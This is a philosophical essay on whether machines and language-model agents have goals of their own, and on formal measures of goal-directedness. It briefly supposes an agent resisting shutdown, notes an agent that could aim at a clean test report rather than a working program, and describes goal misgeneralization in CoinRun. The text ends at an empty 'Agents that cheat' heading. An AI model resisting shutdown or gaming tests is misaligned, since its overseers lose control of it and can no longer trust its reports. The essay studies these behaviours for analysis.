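For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in front of the bird. The bird tries a few pellets, finds them good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. On Dretske's view, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

Dretske supports this with a distinction between two kinds of cause, which *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* illustrates with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and the programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor at all. In the bird, the sight of a pellet triggers the peck. The structuring cause is the bird's earlier experience, in which that sight went with something good to eat.

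A clock fails Dretske's first condition, since nothing in it registers the time of day. A torpedo meets the condition, because the signals from its microphones vary with the direction of the noise. But the torpedo never learned to turn its rudder in response. Engineers wired the signals to the rudder because they knew what the signals indicated, so what the signals indicate explains the engineers' behaviour better than the torpedo's.

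Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must have control, and that control comes from learning. This doesn't fit all animals. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest with good control, though it has had no chance to learn.

Dennett uses the same chick against Dretske, asking why natural selection can't give a bird's inner states a meaning over many generations if learning can do so within the bird's life. Dretske replied that there are no innate beliefs, so the chick has no belief about the eggs. One reason to side with him is that without the learning requirement, even a thermostat would count as having beliefs. Butlin mentions another of Dretske's examples, the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must register the season, but it would be odd to say that thought controls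 the change.

Fodor found a different problem, which is that Dretske's account needs a moment when the meaning of the bird's state becomes fixed, but nothing in the bird marks one. Suppose the bird pecks at a red button. If it has finished learning, the state means pellets and the peck is a mistake. If it is still learning, the state may be coming to indicate small red things in general, and the bird has made no mistake.

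### Does training count as learning?

Dretske gave different answers about machines. In correspondence that Dennett quotes, he allowed that an artefact could acquire original intentionality through learning, but not that it could have it when first made. In 1993, according to Butlin, he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had already discussed networks that learn.

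The earlier answer seems right. Butlin describes AlexNet, a network from 2012 that learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into a thousand categories. Some pattern of activity in the trained network may correlate with pictures of pandas. If so, the pattern leads to the answer "panda" because training kept the weights that connect it to that answer. This would meet all three of Dretske's conditions.

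But AlexNet doesn't seem to be after anything, so Butlin thinks that the conditions are too weak. He adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, that is, to how an output helps to bring about later success. His main example is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each situation *s* and move *a*, the program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to come. After a move it corrects the estimate by some fraction of this error:

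*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation. The number *γ*, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a player in a simple game can either pick up a coin, which earns one point and ends the game, or fetch a key, which earns nothing. With the key he can open a door, which earns ten points and also ends the game. All estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error.

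| | Error for fetching the key | New estimate | Error for opening the door | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time through | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second time | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| Third time | 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

The estimate for the coin can never go above one. After its second trip through the door, the program will therefore prefer the key, which has never earned it a point. It has learned to fetch the key because of what the key leads to.

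AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The same is true of a language model in pre-training, so Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with no other training are not agents. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, such as repairing a program, where the reward depends on the result. Like fetching the key, opening the right file brings no reward in itself, but it changes what the agent can do next. An agent that learned this way meets Butlin's condition. It continues to meet the condition after the developers stop changing the weights, because its actions still result from that learning.

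Butlin applies the condition strictly. He denies that a second network trained only to copy the Atari program's moves would be an agent, because its own training would match moves to situations without taking account of what the moves led to. Yet a copy with exactly the same weights would play every future game as the original does. Its history would explain how it came to fetch keys, but an opponent trying to reach the key first would need to know only that it fetches them.

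Training can therefore give a machine a goal that no programmer wrote into it. Developers choose the reward, but a dog trainer also chooses the tricks and the biscuits, and the dog still learns to sit for a biscuit. But food would be good for a hungry dog even without trainers, and it is hard to see how ten points in a video game are good for the program.

### Kant's watch and Kant's tree

In his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes what a watch lacks. He first imagines a traveller who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a country that seems uninhabited. The traveller will conclude that somebody drew it, because wind and waves are so unlikely to have produced it. The hexagon, like a watch, has a purpose that comes from outside it.

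Kant thinks a tree is different because it is in a way both cause and effect of itself. It produces other trees of the same kind. It also produces itself as it grows, by turning what it absorbs into its own material. Its parts also depend on one another. The leaves grow from the tree but also keep it alive, and a tree that keeps losing them will die.

In a watch, one wheel moves another but doesn't produce it. A watch doesn't make other watches, replace a missing part or repair itself. Kant says a machine has only the power to move, while a living thing also has a power to form its own material. In a living thing, every part is both an end and a means.

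The torpedo fails this test as clearly as the watch does. A language model agent comes only slightly closer to passing. Training adjusted its weights to one another, so in that respect its parts did shape one another. But the agent doesn't make the chips it runs on, and a technician replaces any that fail.

Kant thought that we have to judge living things as if they had purposes in order to study them, but that this gives us no knowledge of real purposes in nature. Biologists often explain the behaviour of bacteria and plants by their goals. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, take a Kantian approach to whether such agency is real or just a useful fiction. Many who have followed Kant on the tree are less cautious than he was, because they think that science can now explain how a thing's parts produce one another.

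### What a living thing needs

Jonas objected that the torpedo has no needs, and he explained need by metabolism. A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, whereas an animal must constantly replace its matter by taking things in from outside, and it dies if it stops for long. A torpedo can sit in a storeroom with its motor off and remain a torpedo, unharmed. Jonas concluded that living things have a concern with their own existence that machines lack.

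In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela combined Jonas's idea with Kant's. They drew on autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept Varela had developed with Humberto Maturana. A living cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes its own components, including the membrane that holds the network together. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself. On this view, the bacterium's needs give it a standard by which things can go well or badly, and no outside observer has to supply one.

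Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno used a similar idea to define functions in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). Roughly, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that produces and maintains the part. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. This account works for Millikan's imaginary double, the living body that came together by chance. The double's heart has a function as soon as it helps to keep the double alive, even though the heart has no history.

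### The case against ends in AI systems

Several recent writers use these ideas to argue that AI systems have no ends of their own. Jaeger (2023) argues that living things make themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas someone else gives an algorithm both its target and its surroundings. He adds that engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, while cells have no such separation. He also thinks that algorithms deal with well-defined problems, but an animal first has to work out what its problems are. He thinks true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge in artificial systems.

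Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, test language models against three requirements for autonomous agency. An agent must produce itself as a distinct individual through its own activity. It must generate its own norms, the standards by which its actions succeed or fail. It must also be a source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that language models fail the first two requirements and partly fail the third, and they liken ChatGPT to a library that talks.

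Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that we need notions such as norms and intentions to understand purposive systems, from the simplest precursors of cells to human beings.

Present AI systems don't produce themselves. If someone switches off a server, the weights stay on the disk unchanged. The claim that AI systems lack initiative is less certain. A chatbot waits for a message, but developers can set up an agent to run for days, watch for events and start new tasks. The user still gives the first instruction, but many people also start work only when an employer tells them to.

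Jaeger's point that somebody else supplies an algorithm's target is weaker still. It repeats the condition about origin, which the case of the sleeper's robot is a good reason to drop. Not every problem an agent faces is well defined, either. A user who asks an agent to find out why customers are leaving hasn't said which records matter or what would count as an answer.

So the argument has to rest on self-production. But it doesn't obviously follow that something that doesn't produce itself has no goals. A chess program goes for checkmate in position after position, and making its own chips wouldn't make it any better at this. Self-production might give it a reason to care about the result, though.

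### Flames, hunger strikers and robots that repair themselves

A candle flame also maintains the conditions of its existence. It melts and vaporises the wax it burns, and the hot air rising from it draws in fresh oxygen. Hardly anyone would say the flame has an end of its own. Mossio and his co-authors exclude it from their definition of function because it doesn't produce distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. This is reasonable for defining function, since a flame has no organs, but it is less clear why having several parts should give a thing something to lose.

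A better reason is that the flame can't do anything about a shortage. It goes out when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium changes direction when the sugar gets thinner. But this explains the bacterium's ends partly by how it steers, and a torpedo can steer too. So self-maintenance alone does not seem to be enough to give something ends of its own.

It isn't necessary for every purpose either. A prisoner on hunger strike may be starving himself to death for a political cause. His purpose is as much his own as any, yet pursuing it destroys the conditions of his existence. Defenders of the organisational view can reply that only a creature with needs could have come to care about a cause. They can also say that a habit or a way of life may maintain itself, as a body does, since practising a habit keeps it from fading.

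This reply helps, but it makes the condition easier to meet. If a self-maintaining pattern of behaviour can have ends, metabolism isn't essential, and a machine might have such a pattern. Present language models mostly don't, because their weights don't strengthen with use or fade without it. A system that kept learning from its own actions would be a closer match.

Defenders also have to say what counts as maintaining oneself. People wind and repair a clock because it tells the time well, so its activity helps to keep it in existence. Companies likewise keep running a language model that customers will pay for. The fact that other people do the maintenance isn't enough to rule these cases out, because a cuckoo chick has needs even though foster parents feed it. The relevant difference is that the chick uses the food to build its own body, while a clock does nothing towards its own repair.

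A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger does a little more for itself. Jonas would point out that the robot still exists when its battery is flat and that anyone can recharge and restart it, whereas nobody can revive a mouse that has starved to death. But some seeds remain dormant for centuries, and tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss, can dry out until their metabolism practically stops and then revive in water. It would be odd to say that a dried tardigrade has nothing to lose.

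Suppose that the sleeper's robot wears out quickly and survives only by digging up ore and making new parts for itself, including parts for the machinery that makes them. It would then meet Kant's condition as well as the organisational one, even though engineers built the first version. Jonas might still ask whether anything matters to it. But if these accounts are right about bacteria, which have no feelings as far as anyone knows, it is hard to see why they should exclude this robot. So these accounts give a reason to deny that present AI systems have purposes of their own, but not to deny that any artefact could.

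### Having a goal and having something to lose

A chess program protects its king because losing the king means losing the game, but nothing bad happens to the program when it loses. By contrast, drought is bad for an oak, though the oak may have no goal in any sense that involves learning or working out what to do.

Steering, learning and sensitivity to later rewards are therefore evidence about whether a thing has goals, while metabolism and self-production are evidence about whether anything is good or bad for it. The torpedo has a goal in the thin sense that it steers, but nothing is good or bad for it. An agent that learned to take useful intermediate steps has a better claim to a goal, but if Jonas is right, nothing is good or bad for that agent either.

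In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) challenge this separation. On one common theory, a life goes better for someone when he gets what he wants. If that is true, anything with desires has something to gain or lose, whether or not it has a metabolism. They argue that some AI systems already have desires on most theories of desire, and that such systems may have wellbeing even if they are not conscious.

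Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is from Smallville, a simulated town where researchers gave 25 characters a language model and a written memory. One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited others, asked what activities they would like and changed its plans accordingly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little else besides the party connects these conversations. This is good evidence that the character had a goal, by much the same standard that Bennett applies to the animal that digs, climbs and waits for food.

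The character's planning is much weaker evidence that cancelling the party would have been bad for the character. A programmer could have replaced the sentence about the party with one about a funeral, and the character would have planned the funeral just as diligently. People's desires change too, but a person who gives up on a party still has to eat, and may still be lonely. The character seems to have no such interests left once the sentence is gone. Someone who thinks that satisfying a desire is always good for whoever has it won't be persuaded by this. But if their theory counts very simple systems as having desires, they will have to say that satisfying those desires is good for the systems too.

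Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow that growing is good for a plant in some sense, but deny that this gives the plant wellbeing. So something might be good for a thing in at least two senses, and a machine could pursue a goal even if nothing were good for it in either sense. An agent might resist a shutdown only because it can't finish a repair while it is switched off. Predicting whether it will resist requires knowing how strongly it pursues the repair, which we can find out without first deciding whether the shutdown would harm it.

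## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

We need a numerical measure of how strongly an agent pursues a repair. Dennett thought we should credit a system with goals if doing so helps us predict it, but he never gave a formula. Computer scientists have since proposed several. They describe a system by its policy, which is a (possibly probabilistic) rule for what it does in each situation. They represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a mouse, it might assign 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

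### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of explanation of a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation lists how the system responds to each input. An "agent" explanation attributes a goal to the system and predicts that it will do whatever best achieves that goal, apart from some mistakes. Since either kind can be applied to any system, the paper compares how well each predicts what the system did.

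If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows its particular curve, which Newton's laws predict directly. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well by reacting only to the current position, without looking ahead. A list of the network's weights would be enormous, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

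To make this exact, let *x* be the inputs the system has received and *y* its outputs. Each possible device *d* gives those outputs a certain probability, *d*(*y* | *x*). The observer does not know which device it might be, so Orseau and colleagues take an average over all the candidates, with weights *w* that add up to one:

*M*<sub>device</sub>(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*<sub>*d*</sub> · *d*(*y* | *x*)

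They calculate *M*<sub>agent</sub> in the same way from a list of possible goals. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

They tested the formula on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to its own last move and to what was directly in front of it. This gave 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were about 10<sup>14</sup> different devices, not counting those that sometimes made mistakes.

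The table shows each explanation's penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the explanation assigned to the triangle's actual moves. A lower penalty is better, and each extra point means that the assigned probability was about 2.7 times lower.

| What the triangle did | Device penalty | Agent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
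| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned off towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon, but its moves were still about 100,000 times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The balloon was hard to reach, so even a roundabout route to it was good evidence of a goal.

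The results also depend on the goals the observer allows an agent to have. The triangle that changed direction halfway counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals occasionally. Otherwise, the agent penalty would have been 92.1 and the triangle would have counted as a device. The list of goals did not include avoiding walls, so the experiment did not test that goal as an explanation of the wall-following triangle, although they remark that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls.

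The random triangle was rated 92 per cent likely to be a device. But giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have produced a penalty of 138.6, lower than that of either explanation. The 92 per cent therefore means only that the device explanation was the less bad of the two.

One could try to avoid these problems by including every possible device and goal, but the result would still depend on how they are weighted. Orseau and colleagues consider counting any computer program as a device, with shorter programs getting more weight. But some programs plan towards goals, so a device could then imitate any agent for a fixed penalty. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This can favour agents too much, because the formula doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so they propose reducing the weight of goals to compensate.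 Given these choices, it makes sense that they call the result a subjective probability.

Including every goal causes trouble too. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, report a proof that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to achieve some goal in some imagined environment. We can always suppose that a system believes it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. Dennett's lectern, described as wanting only to stay where it is, is an example. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for recognising agents by their behaviour, although they doubt that such a contrived belief would ever be a useful explanation. Orseau and colleagues could reply that contrived goals take longer to state and so should get very little weight. This is reasonable, but the answer then depends largely on how the goals are weighted.

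*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting rationally on them. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters.) This check doesn't compare rival explanations, so it needs no weights for them, but it needs a model of what goes on inside the system.

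### Would it have acted differently?

A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) worry that a method that looks only at a system's actual behaviour might mistake this rock for an agent. They also point out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing it by a goal can hardly be shorter than describing what it does.

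"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but ice makes it slip to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that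 wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the new ice, will start choosing left.

In symbols, let π be the mouse's policy and *m* the way in which the results depend on its moves. Let do(*m*) mean that an experimenter has set things up in that way. The test looks for two arrangements, *m* and *m*′, such that, with everything else held fixed,

*P*(π | do(*m*)) ≠ *P*(π | do(*m*′))

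This difference must also disappear when the experimenter makes the mouse's moves have no effect. If the mouse was adapting for the sake of a result, it no longer has a reason to adapt.

A similar experiment distinguishes ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

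A thermostat fails the test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat by itself.

Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The finished policy, with its weights fixed, generally is not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Aquinas would have agreed about the thermostat, but he thought only a mind could give a mindless thing its direction. A training process can pass Kenton's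 test without having a mind.

A homing torpedo also fails. Its negative feedback corrects its course when the ship turns, but if its rudder started to work in reverse, the torpedo would keep steering away from the ship. A helmsman whose rudder reversed would soon learn to turn the wheel the other way.

An agent built on a language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed, but if an error message shows that two commands have been swapped, it may switch to the other. We could call this a new policy or the old policy applied to new information. Kenton's definition doesn't settle which, though for most practical purposes it matters more that the agent adapted.

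### A score for the mouse

Kenton's test gives a yes or a no, whereas Dennett and Bennett both thought that having goals is a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. One calculates it as follows:

1. Decide which variable counts as the system's decision, and choose a utility function *U*.
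2. For each level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.
3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the result of predicting by pure chance.

The second step allows for agents that are not very good at getting what they want. Making the policies as random as possible ensures that they contain no assumptions except the goal and the level of success. The formula is:

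MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( ln π′(*D* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over the policies π′ from step 2. The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, each with *n* options, and *s* is what the system observes before deciding. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the system actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues apply this to a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. When there is only one decision, the policies in step 2 give each option a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*βu*</sup>, where *u* is the option's expected utility. When *β* is zero, the mouse moves at random, and the higher *β* is, the more consistently it pursues the goal of reaching the cheese.

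With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction has *β* = ln 2, which gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of that prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

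A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. Anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions. A mouse that made ten such choices perfectly would score 6.9, but that wouldn't mean it wanted the cheese ten times as much, because the score measures how much evidence there is that the behaviour serves the goal.

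The score also depends on what kind of mistakes we expect. MacDermott and colleagues measured simple programs in a small grid world with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the program towards it. A program that always made the best move scored 37.8 for the goal its designers had set. A program that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for that goal, probably because the policies in step 2 rarely make costly mistakes, while random mistakes are as common next to the cliff as anywhere else. When the researchers searched for the utility function that best fitted this second program, it scored 26.1.

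### A score for the arrow

MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss arrows, but we can apply their formula to one. The figures below are our own calculation. Suppose a target moves left or right at random just after the archer releases the arrow. We treat the arrow's flight as a decision between left and right, with hitting the target as the goal. Whichever way the arrow flies, it hits half the time, so the goal predicts its flight no better than guessing and the score is 0. A perfect homing torpedo in the same situation always turns the way its target went, so it scores 0.69, like the perfect mouse.

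Suppose the target stays still, on the left or the right, and the archer sees it and aims correctly. If we again treat the arrow's flight as the decision, and the archer's aim as what the arrow "observes", the arrow always flies towards the target, and it too scores 0.69.

| Situation | What we treat as choosing | Chance of a hit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves after release | The arrow's flight | 0.5 | 0 |
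| Target moves after launch | The torpedo's course | 1 | 0.69 |
| Target stays still, archer aims well | The arrow's flight, given the aim | 1 | 0.69 |
| Target stays still, archer aims well | The archer's aim | 1 | 0.69 |

The last two rows describe the same shot. We can credit either the archer or the arrow with the full score, depending on which we treat as choosing, and the formula gives no basis for preferring one over the other. A marble in a bowl also scores 0.69 if we treat its rolling as a decision, since it rolls back towards the bottom from either side.

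Moving the target after the release helps test whether the arrow itself pursues the target, because the arrow then has to respond to something the archer did not know, but this kind of test doesn't help with the marble, which responds to a flick in either direction.

Kenton's test separates the archer from the arrow more directly. Suppose the archer's arrows start to drift left. An archer who notices will aim further right, but the arrow doesn't adjust and goes wherever the aim and the drift take it. In a model that includes the aim, the flight and the hit, the test therefore identifies the aim as the decision and the hit as its goal. It also excludes the marble, which would roll off just as readily if somebody turned the bowl upside down.

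This works only if the model includes the archer's aim. Kenton and colleagues show why by modelling a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the test classifies the blueprint as a decision whose goal is correct readings. Without the blueprint, it classifies the thermometer as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Similarly, if we leave out the archer's aim, the arrow's flight will look like a decision, because it would have been different if hitting the target had required a different flight.

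### When the cheese is out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections by changing the mouse example. In one version there is no cheese, so every path is equally good and we can't tell a mouse searching for cheese from one just wandering. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

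The score does not have that consequence. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is always 0 for a goal that the system's decisions cannot affect. Purely random behaviour also scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that when there is no cheese, 0 is the highest score any behaviour could get, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean the goal is absent.

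The mouse is in the same position as Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese, we have to provide some. We can't provide the Holy Grail, but we could plant a false clue and see whether the searchers follow it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine that the mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes. If the utility function counts only where the mouse ends up, the score is again 0. If it also counts how soon the mouse gets there, and one route is shorter, the score may be higher. They take this to show that the answer depends on how we set up the problem. They are right, but this is a fairly minor problem for the measure, since wanting to reach a place and wanting to reach it quickly are different goals.

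### Which cheese does the mouse want?

A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just a full stomach. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, for example winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. They think this is very hard in general, and that defining every goal precisely enough to do it would be impractical outside toy examples.

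In MacDermott's experiments in the grid with the cliff, the researchers rewarded programs for reaching a goal area of one, two, three or four squares. The programs always behaved in the best way for the reward they had, but their scores for that reward were 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Many policies do well when the area is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal.

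When the researchers instead looked for the best-fitting utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The programs always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a goal consisting of only the nearest squares predicted their behaviour better than their actual goal did. An observer who trusted the score would have concluded that a program's goal was to reach those particular squares, when its actual goal was to reach any of the four.

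We can correct this mistake by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the program goes to the others. Similarly, we can offer the mouse bread instead of cheese, though it may go for the bread only because it has learned that cheese often follows. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments like these can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent observes everything relevant, pursues its goal perfectly and behaves consistently in new environments, and the observer is free to design those environments. These strong assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

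Telling a means from an end is a special case of the problem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a goal only through an intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the goal, as long as any utility function over the intermediate result is allowed. So if the mouse can get cheese only by reaching a certain square, we can't tell from the score whether it wants the cheese or likes the square. Kenton's test can distinguish these possibilities by making the cheese independent of the square, at least if the mouse learns about the change.

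The definitions can therefore meet the objection about fineness whenever an experimenter can create a situation in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. If no such situation can be created, we can't use the measures to tell the goals apart, but the choice between them also makes no difference to any prediction we could check.

### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation has two mice in the grid, each of which can smell the cheese and watch the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it. MacDermott's score was designed for a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it. Game-theoretic methods can handle such cases, where agents reason about each other, but the calculations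 grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Kenton and colleagues' method can handle some systems that contain several agents. In a common reinforcement learning design, for example, an "actor" chooses actions using the rewards predicted by a "critic". The actor's goal is to choose actions with high predicted reward, and the critic's is to predict reward accurately. The method correctly identifies them as two agents with different goals. But it fails when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues admit this and hope to correct it.

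A group with a shared goal, such as a rowing crew, might sometimes be a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when a group counts as an agent and finds that earlier work lacked a general answer, because it either measured group behaviour without a criterion for agency or covered only particular fields. For now, the objection about several agents stands against MacDermott's score and partly against Kenton's test. This means the current methods are incomplete, but not that goals can't be measured.

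### Is the score a fact about the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue for the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure shows only how well a system fits a formal model that somebody chose. They recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect goals. But they allow that the measures may be useful as long as researchers state their assumptions.

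Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system would help. In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and these programs did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because networks with very different weights can do the same task.

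The experiment seems too weak to support this. Each network had learned its own task, so its weights must have contained what the task required, even though the other programs failed to find it. Studying a network's activity instead of its raw weights may also work better, as it did when Anthropic's researchers found the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the scores depend on choices, as the archer and the arrow show. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about agency in general. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent, we have to choose where the thermostat ends and the room begins, which variables to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. Abel and colleagues call these choices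 a reference frame and describe them as arbitrary.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that measuring agency this way would make it belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system, and proposes examining how the system processes information instead. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the measures because they make the observer's interpretation explicit, as a list of candidate goals. It adds that a high score shows only that the system behaves as if it were pursuing some goal, not that the goal is its own.

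The score depends on the frame, but once we have fixed the variables and the goal, it is a fact that the torpedo scores 0.69 and the arrow 0 when the target moves after release. Speed also depends on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Dennett likewise said that it is a fact whether the intentional stance works.

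Some frames are also better than others. A model that includes the arrow's flight but leaves out the archer would fail to predict what happens when the arrows start to drift. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain, in which case "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the choice.

However, some choices are up to the observer, and they can hide what we most want to know. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system gets the maximum score if we count its own actions as the goal, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. They also warn that we may miss a goal if we don't think to measure the right variable. For example, if we score a program-repairing agent only on whether the tests pass, it could get the maximum score whether its goal is a working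 program or a clean test report, and we couldn't tell from the score that we had left out the variable that separates the two.

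## What tests of language model agents show about their goals

Developers can also overlook a variable like this when they train an agent. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The program earned its reward by getting the coin, which was always at the end of the level. After training, the researchers put the coin in other places. The program still dodged the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

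The designers wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But in training, going for the coin and running to the end had always earned the same reward, so training could not favour one over the other. Someone who inferred the program's goal from the designers' intention, or from the reward, would have wrongly expected it to go for the coin wherever it was. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in even a small share of the training levels, the program missed it much less often.

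When a torpedo follows a decoy, its engineers know that it homes on noise, because they built it to. But nobody built the CoinRun program to run to the end of the level. Reaching the end may not even be its goal, since a habit of moving right would have produced the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, we would need levels where the way to the end sometimes leads left.

### Agents that cheat

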